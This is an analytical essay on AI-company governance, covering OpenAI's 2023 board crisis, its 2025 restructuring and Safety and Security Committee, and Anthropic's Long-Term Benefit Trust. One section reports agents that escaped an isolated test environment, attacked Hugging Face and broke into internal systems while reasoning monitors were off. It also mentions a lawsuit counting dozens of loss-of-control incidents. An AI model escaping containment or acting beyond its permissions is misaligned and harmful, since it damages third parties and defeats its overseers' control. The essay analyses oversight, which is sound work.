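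The GPT-4 Turbo example is the weakest of the three. Sutskever, a director who voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, had included it in his memo. But when a lawyer asked him in 2025 whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board's safety review, he said he didn't know. He had relied on Murati's account and had not spoken to the company lawyer concerned. The accusation against Altman may still be right, but Sutskever's answer suggests that the board's information was poor.

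The directors complained about more than releases. McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director about McCauley's view of Toner's place on the board, and that directors worried about conflicts of interest he had not disclosed. Zilis, however, said that Altman and Brockman had told the board about their financial interest in Helion, an energy company with which OpenAI was considering a deal, and did not vote on the deal.

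Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). OpenAI relies mainly on the WilmerHale review, which found that concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances did not lead to the dismissal. When Taylor presented the findings, he called it "simply a breakdown in trust" (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

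This finding offers only limited reassurance about safety. WilmerHale also found that the board's statement of 17 November accurately described its reasons, and that statement said Altman's lack of candour kept the board from doing its job, which included overseeing safety. A board can have no complaint about a particular product and still be unable to judge the next one. Nothing in the published summary contradicts the testimony about ChatGPT.

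Some of the witnesses had reasons to be hostile. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. Sutskever had reasons to favor the company, because he still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, so his evidence against Altman deserves more weight. Two directors with different loyalties gave matching accounts of whether management told the board about ChatGPT, and it seems reasonable to believe them on that point.

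### Whether staff and investors held a veto

Formal power is what a company's documents allow someone to do, while effective power is what they can do and make last once everyone else has responded. OpenAI's documents didn't allow the staff or Microsoft to reverse a dismissal, but in practice they reversed one in five days.

They could do so because OpenAI depended on its staff, and Microsoft's offer let employees leave together and keep working under the same leaders. Microsoft had invested $13 billion over five years and had obtained greater rights to OpenAI's intellectual property in 2023, so it had less to fear from a collapse than an ordinary investor would. Nadella testified that the technology would not simply disappear if OpenAI imploded, adding, "We have agency." If the directors had held out, they might have kept full legal control of OpenAI but lost nearly all its staff.

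The letter's 750 signatures are good evidence of what the staff could force the board to do, but much weaker evidence of what they thought of the board's reasons or of Altman's honesty. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and said he was not worried about losing his shares. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Many others may have wanted Altman back for his own sake or been thinking about their shares.

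"Veto" is slightly too strong a word, because the directors could legally have refused to give way, and Murati texted Altman during the weekend that they "don't care if everyone quits". But a power that a board can use only by letting the company collapse is little help in ordinary decisions, such as delaying a model for more testing, so a safety argument should not assume that directors will use it.

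### Changed premises and revealed premises

The crisis at OpenAI undermined safety arguments in two ways that other corporate events can too. An event can make a true premise false, as a new owner might by abolishing a safety officer's right to stop a release, or it can reveal that a premise was already false.

| Premise | What happened | Changed or revealed |
|---|---|---|
| The board can dismiss the chief executive and make it last. | The directors dismissed Altman and took him back within five days. | Revealed to be false |
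| The board hears about releases beforehand. | Former directors testified that nobody told them about ChatGPT's launch. | Revealed to be false, if the testimony is right |
| Staff and investors cannot overrule the board. | The employees' letter and Microsoft's offer forced a reversal. | Revealed to be false |
| The directors have experience in AI safety. | Three directors left, and Campbell testified that the new ones lacked the same kind of safety experience. | Changed |
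| Microsoft has no place in the boardroom. | Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. | Changed |

When an event makes a premise false, the developer has to check the safety arguments it still relies on and any it makes later. Its earlier decisions can stand, because the premise was true when it made them. When an event reveals that a premise was already false, the developer also has to review the earlier decisions that relied on that premise.

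Suppose OpenAI's argument for releasing GPT-4 in March 2023 had included the claim that the directors would step in if management ignored a serious problem. If Toner's testimony is right, the directors did not know about the release beforehand, so the claim was already false when OpenAI released the model. The release decision would need review even though nothing about GPT-4 changed in November. The review might well end quickly, since tests of the model's capabilities may have been enough to justify the release. A claim about the directors' experience in safety would need checking only from 21 November onwards.

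It can be hard to say how far back a review should go. No single event took away the board's effective power at OpenAI. Microsoft's investment grew, employees came to own valuable shares, and, according to Sutskever, a dismissal was not feasible in the preceding year. The safest starting point is the last date on which good evidence shows the premise was true. For the premise that the board hears about releases, that date would be some time before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, a year before the crisis.

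### Why the board lost

One explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no notice, did not investigate fully and did not let Altman respond. They did not expect to destabilize the company. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he had not spoken to several of the people it named. "It didn't occur to me", he said. He also hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. If this is the whole explanation, a more experienced board could have succeeded under the same structure by gathering evidence first-hand and securing a successor.

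The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". If he was right, giving the notice that WilmerHale found lacking might have prevented the dismissal. Explaining the decision also failed to win over Murati, whose support mattered most. She texted Altman that the directors had told her their reasons for dismissing him, but she still worked for his return.

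Others conclude that no board could have resisted so much financial pressure. Advanced AI needs enormous computing power, and Sutskever told the court that without funding "there is no big computer". A nonprofit that depends on an investor for computers and on shares to keep its staff can lose its computers and staff if it defies the investor and employees. McCauley concluded that governments should regulate advanced AI, since leaving such decisions to one chief executive is "very suboptimal" when the public good is at stake, according to MEXC. The speed of the reversal supports the view that no board could have resisted. But the board tested the structure only once and did it badly, so the crisis cannot show what a well-prepared board would have achieved.

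The third explanation is that the dismissal was unjustified and the reversal corrected a mistake. Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and testified that the directors had offered little justification, according to Quartz (2026). WilmerHale found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and the new board expressed full confidence in him. Murati said her criticisms of him were "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to remain chief executive.

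That evidence is respectable, but it does not show that the dismissal was wrong. Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, and WilmerHale found that the directors had the discretion to decide. The two directors who oversaw the review had also joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, although Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. The jury's verdict does not show that the dismissal was wrong either, because Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

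Poor process and financial pressure probably both contributed, but the published evidence does not show how much each did. Which of the three explanations is right matters less for a safety argument than for deciding what to fix. Even if Altman deserved to return, the staff and Microsoft showed that they could reverse the board's decision, and they could do the same when the board was right. Training and better procedures would help an inexperienced board, but they would not make OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computers.

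### What OpenAI reassessed afterwards

In March 2024, after the crisis, OpenAI announced three new directors, new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and extra board committees, including one on mission and strategy. Altman rejoined the board at the same time. The hotline is the change most relevant to the former directors' complaints, since it lets employees report problems without going through the chief executive.

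OpenAI appears never to have published a reassessment of its safety claims. In the message announcing his return, Altman promised further investment in safety, and Taylor promised better governance and a review of recent events. WilmerHale then examined why the board had dismissed Altman, but not whether past releases had relied on a board that was poorly informed or unable to act. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which gave the board the right to reverse management's decisions.

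A reassessment could have been short. OpenAI could have listed its releases since ChatGPT, identified any whose safety argument depended on the directors stepping in, and explained why each of those models was safe enough without their intervention. The company would also have had to explain why it expected the board to be able to reverse a future release decision, given that the board's most important decision had just been undone within a week.

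## Comparing safety powers before and after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI replaced most of its board after the 2023 crisis but kept its legal structure. In October 2025 it changed that structure, while almost the same directors stayed in charge. Its for-profit arm, a limited liability company that the nonprofit managed directly, became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation through a special class of shares.

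OpenAI first proposed a bigger change in December 2024, when it planned to let the new company run the whole business while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California each investigated, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change of plan to pressure from the two offices.

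The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the final version of the restructuring in return for 20 concessions from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out California's terms. On 28 October, the day OpenAI completed the restructuring, Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with nearly the same terms.

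### Choosing what to compare

A developer that keeps a register of what makes each governance premise true and who can change it can compare two legal structures by filling in the register again for the new one. It should match the entries by function rather than by name. In OpenAI's restructuring, for example, the SSC moved from the body that ran the business to a separate body that relies on a contract with the business. A quick reader would miss this change because the SSC kept its name and its chair. A rule's wording can also stay the same while different people gain control of the document that contains it.

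OpenAI's safety powers after the restructuring should be compared with those it had before October 2025, because earlier safety arguments relied on the structure then in place. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers who had campaigned against the original plan, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal but a significant downgrade from the nonprofit's earlier control. Both judgements can be right, but no safety argument relied on the December proposal, because it never took effect.

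| Subject | Before the restructuring | From 28 October 2025 | Who can change the new arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | The nonprofit's board managed the for-profit arm directly. | The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors. It can remove them, and so, within limits, can two-thirds of the shareholders. | The PBC, with the Foundation's written approval |
| What directors may consider | The mission came before profit in every decision. | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions. Elsewhere directors balance it against other interests. | The PBC, with the Foundation's written approval |
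| Profit caps | Investors' returns had a ceiling, and the nonprofit had a right to all profits above it. | The nonprofit has no right to such profits. | Nobody has to; the right is gone. |
| The nonprofit's stake | About 2%, according to 2023 press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares | The PBC can dilute the stake by issuing shares. |
| The SSC's place | A committee of the nonprofit's board | The same | California and OpenAI together, since neither can end the memorandum alone |
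| The SSC's powers | Oversight of safety practices, and the power to halt releases | The same powers, which now reach the PBC through a contract | The Foundation and the PBC, after notifying California of any material change to the SSC's authority |
| Overlap between boards | One board governed the whole enterprise. | Two boards had the same members, apart from the SSC's chair. | The Foundation, which must have a second director outside the PBC's board within a year |
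| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | OpenAI had reserved it for the nonprofit to govern. | The nonprofit has only the powers listed above. | Nobody has to; the reservation is gone. |

### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. This right does not depend on its 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell most of its ordinary shares and still choose the whole board. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated public benefit, sell the business, or issue more Class N shares or most other new shares that carry a vote on directors.

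The Foundation's right to remove directors is weaker, because shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about nine in ten of the other shares must support it. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 10%, about three in four would be enough. Shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. With enough votes, outside investors can therefore remove a director for being cautious, but the Foundation picks the replacement.

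Overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except the SSC's chair was also a PBC director. If the PBC's board made a reckless decision, nearly the same people would decide whether to replace it. Not For Private Gain warns that the power to hire and fire would mean almost nothing if these directors were loyal mainly to the company. The attorneys general responded by requiring yearly training on the directors' separate duties. This may help a conscientious director who is unsure which duty applies, but it will do little to change one who has come to identify with the business.

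Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board also decides whether to give up the Class N shares. The nonprofit could also have given up control under the old structure, but its directors had no second job at the company that would benefit.

### The rule that only the mission counts

An ordinary PBC's directors must weigh shareholders' interests along with the public benefit. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The same rule covers everything the SSC does.

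Suppose a three-month delay for more testing would cost $2 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh shareholders' loss against the benefits of the delay, but OpenAI's directors cannot. They could still argue that the money would fund safety research, or that the delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, because both arguments concern the mission. The rule therefore removes one reason for releasing a risky model, but directors who want to release it can usually find a reason based on the mission.

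OpenAI has not published how it decides which issues concern safety and security. Halting a dangerous release clearly qualifies, but a cut to the monitoring team's budget could pass as an ordinary spending decision, in which profit counts. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. Before the restructuring, nobody had to make this distinction, because the mission came first in every decision.

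### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The SSC oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He also receives the information the PBC's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety and security.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. These thresholds are levels of dangerous capability, such as skill in cyberattacks, and each level requires certain safeguards. A model passes if it stays below a threshold or has the required safeguards. The thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody thought to define, so the SSC needs this power to act on a new kind of risk.

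The memorandum describes these powers as a continuation of existing practice, so the SSC gained little new authority over models. But the restructuring changed how the nonprofit can enforce the committee's decisions. If managers had ignored the committee before October 2025, the nonprofit's board could have given them a direct order. Now the Foundation would have to enforce its contract with the PBC or replace the PBC's directors, most of whom also sit on the Foundation's board.

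The two documents that define the committee's authority remain unpublished. One is the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that set out its powers, of which the California Attorney General's memorandum quotes a single clause. The other is the contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. California was to receive the contract, but the public has not seen it. Several points that matter to a safety argument probably depend on its wording:

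- Does a release need the committee's consent, or does it go ahead unless the committee objects?
- Does the approval right cover training and internal testing, or only release to customers?
- How much notice must managers give, and what must they hand over?

A safety argument can reasonably rely on the SSC's power to halt a public release, but it would be a guess to assume that the SSC could also stop a dangerous experiment inside the company.

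The Foundation's finances also give SSC members a reason to hurry. Its warrant grants it more shares if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. The 26% stake implied a valuation of about $500 billion, so the target is roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. SSC members may not consider this, but they are also directors of the Foundation, which would receive the shares.

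### What the attorneys general can do

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, an amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice counts only once it contains all the material facts, and the Attorney General can hire experts to study it at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not give the state a veto, so an attorney general who opposed a change would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court.

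The list does not name some important changes, including a stock market listing, the deletion of the mission-only rule (which is separate from the mission itself), and a decision to give up the Class N shares. Giving up those shares would presumably count as a change of control, however. The memorandum requires advance notice of changes to the SSC's authority but does not specify how many days. It also does not require OpenAI to publish these notices, so outside reviewers of a safety argument may learn of a change only after it has happened.

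The memorandum makes outside enforcement more definite. The attorneys general used to have authority over the nonprofit's management of the entire business, but only under general charity law. They now supervise less of the business but can cite specific written promises. Senior PBC managers must be available to meet with California's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI cannot withdraw from the memorandum on its own, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

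### The SSC's record on releases

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes in a report on OpenAI's compliance, the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter said management had not pushed back.

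A power that the SSC has used is better than one it has never used, and Kolter testified to its use under oath. But Kolter was describing a committee that Kolter belongs to, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or whether this happened before or after the restructuring. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because the delays were short and did little harm to the business. Anyone relying on the SSC would want to know how managers respond when it asks for a delay that would do the business serious harm.

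In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a valuable product for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence about the SSC, because managers can shelve a model without the board. Anyone citing the decision in a safety argument should treat it as evidence about the present managers, whom a new board could replace.

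### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI only realised its models were responsible after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, so OpenAI's legal structure is unlikely to be the main cause of the attack.

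The months before the attack are more informative about governance than the attack itself. Not For Private Gain reconstructs those months from OpenAI's technical report and other public accounts. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. The automated monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

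Employees apparently made each of these safety decisions, while the mission-only rule binds directors. The rule could have affected the outcome only if someone had brought the problem to the board or the directors had already insisted on stricter testing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but that covers only its role after the attack.

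In response, OpenAI paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains these measures in detail but does not mention the SSC. The committee may still have been closely involved, but an announcement about when to pause and resume training would have been a natural place to mention its approval.

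Two disputes bear on whether the committee has the information and resources it needs. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the break-in. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told the SSC and two other oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company says the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns.

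The researchers are not neutral about their own dismissal, and the letter does not prove that staff have stopped speaking up. But a committee of part-time directors depends heavily on what employees are willing to tell it. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the PBC, although the Foundation had hired several people to make grants.

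### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public. It attributes these failures to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

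OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

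The lawsuit is some evidence that outside enforcement is a credible threat. Four months after the attack, the state was asking a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works, along with penalties and the surrender of profits. But Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which would have applied to OpenAI without any restructuring agreement. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether the 2025 terms are enforceable in practice.

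The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In the memorandum, OpenAI had agreed to keep the same Attorney General's office informed about its operations in a timely way. If that is true, the regular meetings have not given the state the information it wanted, and a safety argument should not assume that the Attorney General knows what is happening inside the company.

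### A safety framework that describes the old company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, six months before the restructuring. It leaves release decisions to the company's leaders, overseen by "our Board's Safety and Security Committee", but OpenAI now has two boards. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the framework still did not mention the split between the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation or the committee's power to halt a release, although OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year.

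This error is harmless in one respect, because the SSC has more power than the framework suggests. But staff follow the framework when they prepare a release. An employee who reads that leaders decide and a committee oversees them may not realise that the committee can stop a model that has met every threshold. They may therefore not think to send the committee an awkward result.

The framework also lagged behind the models' capabilities. It left out the safeguards that a model at the highest level, "Critical", would need, because OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated a model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI had not finished the update, so it had to work out the safeguards as it went.

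By then OpenAI had acknowledged the problem. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 28 September it was still working on a way to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to deployment, and said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Whether a revised Preparedness Framework now exists is unconfirmed. Until one appears, a reviewer should treat the April 2025 text as current and check every statement in it about boards and committees against the memorandum.

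In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and with European rules. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. But SB 53's penalties apply to the newer document, which Not For Private Gain considers weaker. For example, it mostly covers models OpenAI offers to outsiders, whereas the Preparedness Framework also applies to models the company uses internally. A safety argument about internal use would again depend on a promise that is harder to enforce.

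### The October 2026 deadlines

The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second Foundation director who does not sit on the PBC's board. In July 2026 the company appointed two new directors, but both joined both boards, so they did not meet the requirement. Both also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. On 9 September, OpenAI announced that the founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies whether AI models threaten the people who make them, would join the Foundation's board and the SSC. The new director said that OpenAI, like the rest of the industry, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low, according to CNMO's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

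CNMO, a Chinese technology outlet, mentions a seat on the Foundation's board but not one on the PBC's. If the appointment is only to the Foundation's board, OpenAI met the deadline about seven weeks early. It would also have gained an SSC member with the technical knowledge to question management's evidence, which may matter more than the formal separation. The PBC's list of directors would show whether OpenAI met the requirement.

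OpenAI also agreed to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None had appeared by early September 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether one was published by the anniversary on 28 October. Critics have asked for the report to cover the SSC's work, but the memorandum requires it only to show progress towards the mission.

### What a stock market listing would change

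OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which lasts as long as it holds the Class N shares. The PBC also could not remove that right without getting the Foundation's approval and notifying California. The Foundation's directors would have to decide whether to approve the removal while bankers and investors were pressing for a simpler structure, and most of those directors would also be on the board of the company that wanted to list.

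Selling new shares would probably dilute the 26% stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. Listing the company on a stock exchange would also let investors with far smaller stakes sue over how the board balances profit against the public benefit. The mission-only rule should protect directors if they are sued over a safety decision, but that protection would depend largely on whether a court agreed that the decision was about safety.

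A stock market listing could also make the structure easier to examine, because US securities rules require companies to describe their share classes and file important contracts. The SSC's approval contract might then become public. Anyone maintaining a safety argument should read that filing before relying on premises from 2025.

### Whether the restructuring strengthened or weakened safety powers

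The attorneys general view the terms favourably. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized", and Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". They can point to a written ban on weighing shareholders' interests in safety decisions, a committee that can halt a model despite favourable test results, and promises that a state can enforce in court. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee has used its power. But Bonta and Jennings negotiated the terms, so they have an interest in presenting them as a success, and Bonta's later lawsuit alleges that OpenAI has the priorities the terms were supposed to prevent.

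Critics think the public lost more than it gained. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta in May to revisit the deal, arguing that it did not adequately protect the nonprofit's mission. The mission used to govern the whole business and now takes priority only in safety and security decisions. The nonprofit also lost its direct authority over managers, its claim on the largest profits and its right to govern AGI. At Musk's trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may be less revealing than it sounds, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can overrule the PBC on safety.

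Despite its criticism, Not For Private Gain reached a mixed assessment in September 2026. It examined 20 commitments and judged OpenAI compliant with five, the only ones for which outsiders could confirm full compliance. It presumed compliance with another eight because no public evidence pointed to a breach. It thought OpenAI might be breaking three, which concern the mission-only rule, the nonprofit's resources and the independence of directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

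Much of the disagreement is about how useful the old powers were. The nonprofit formally had much broader control before the restructuring, but its board's most important decision, firing Sam Altman in 2023, was reversed within a week. Someone who thinks no board could have done better will see the restructuring as replacing broad powers that did not work with narrower ones that might. But if they blame the 2023 directors' poor preparation, they will think OpenAI gave up control that a better board could have used.

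The power to stop a public release appears at least as secure as before the restructuring, because OpenAI has now promised two states to preserve it. Most other powers appear weaker, including those over budgets, strategy and the pace of research. This change is poorly suited to the risks of 2026, because the worst known failure happened in testing, before the power to stop a release could apply.

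| Premise | After the restructuring | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC can halt a release that meets the written risk thresholds. | Strengthened | OpenAI has promised this power to both attorneys general. |
| Someone outside OpenAI can enforce specific safety commitments. | Strengthened | California can take OpenAI to court over the memorandum's terms. |
| A regulator hears before control of the company changes. | Strengthened | The Foundation must give 21 days' notice, though not of every important change. |
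| Directors put the mission ahead of profit. | Weakened | The rule now covers only safety and security decisions. |
| The nonprofit can give managers a direct order. | Weakened | It must use a contract or replace the PBC's directors. |
| Investors cannot remove a cautious director. | Weakened | A two-thirds vote of shareholders can do so. |
| Those who oversee the business have no competing duty to its investors. | Weakened | Most Foundation directors also sit on the PBC's board. |
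| The SSC can stop dangerous training or internal testing. | Unknown | The resolution and the contract that define its powers are unpublished. |
| The SSC learns of serious incidents in time to act. | Unknown | OpenAI has not said what it told the committee before the July attack. |
| The SSC has enough staff to check management's evidence. | Unknown | The Foundation has announced no staff for this work. |
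| At least two Foundation directors are independent of the PBC's board. | Unknown | The September appointment probably meets this requirement, but confirmation is lacking. |
| These powers will survive a stock market listing. | Unknown | OpenAI has not published the terms of a listing. |

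## Who can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got very little power over the company, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its directors and the seven co-founders control just over half of the votes on most other questions.

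The argument that Anthropic's board would stop a dangerous release depends partly on the Trust, because the Trust can replace most of the board. If someone else can take this right away, the argument depends on them as well.

### The design of 2023

Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023 to deal with a gap in ordinary company law. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its decisions harm them, but the general public can't. Only stockholders can elect or remove directors, even at a public benefit corporation. Anthropic created the Trust so that most of its directors would answer to a stockholder with no interest in profit. It meant the Trust for rare decisions with very large consequences, such as whether to test a model properly or rush it to market, and did not expect it to intervene in everyday business.

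The Trust has the same purpose as the company and has seats for five trustees, who hold no financial stake. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, as the Trust's lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, but the company has no vote. Because terms are short, the trustees can easily drop a colleague who does nothing, but they can just as easily drop one who raises unwelcome objections and is right.

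The Trust's power comes from its Class T shares. At first these let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and later a second and a third. The right to elect the third, and so a majority, was due in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the Trust gained this right in November 2024, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis by AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI developers.

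Class T shares also entitle the Trust to advance notice of certain actions. Under the certificate that AI Lab Watch read in 2024, Anthropic had to give five days' notice before selling or transferring shares with half or more of the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the September 2026 certificate also requires notice before the company transfers a sufficiently capable model. The Trust cannot veto these actions itself. It can only use the notice period to persuade its directors or replace them, which would be difficult in five days for trustees who have other jobs.

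The trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if fulfilling the request would clearly take unreasonable expense or effort.

If the trustees neglect their duties, the company can enforce the Trust against them, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough. AI Lab Watch suspected that investors could use this rule to subvert the Trust. Its author later reported, in the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, advice that the rule is normal in Delaware and matters only if the Trust breaks its own rules. That is reassuring about investors, but if the trustees are too relaxed about safety, only the company and its stockholders can take action, and they are the least likely to do so.

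### Three ways to amend it

The lawyers described three routes for changing the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it, although this route closed once the trustees could elect a majority of the directors.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders approves it, with or without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe". It regarded the Trust as an experiment, said it was not ready to recommend the Trust to others, and wanted a way to change it if the design went wrong. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

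If a route requires several parties to consent, any one of them can block a change to the rule. But opponents of the rule will take the easiest route available. The trustees can block the first route, so it doesn't threaten them in a dispute. The Trust's durability therefore depends on how hard the third route is to use, however many safeguards the other two have.

### What the 75% and 85% thresholds applied to

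The certificate of incorporation that AI Lab Watch obtained from the State of Delaware in 2024 set a voting threshold for amending its provisions on Class T stock. The threshold was 75% until November 2025, a year after the Trust gained its majority, and 85% from then on. Neither figure counted the Trust's own votes. Accounts of the Trust often describe these figures more broadly, as the share of votes stockholders needed to overrule it.

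The certificate also let stockholders approve an amendment class by class. From November 2025, this required 75% of the founders' voting shares, half of the Series A shares that early investors bought, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The founders could therefore block an amendment on this route, but not necessarily one backed by 85% of all votes.

Both routes required the agreement of at least 75% of the board as well as a stockholder vote. On a board of five, that meant four directors. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of the directors it had chosen would have had to vote to weaken it, and it could remove them first, so neither route let stockholders bypass the trustees.

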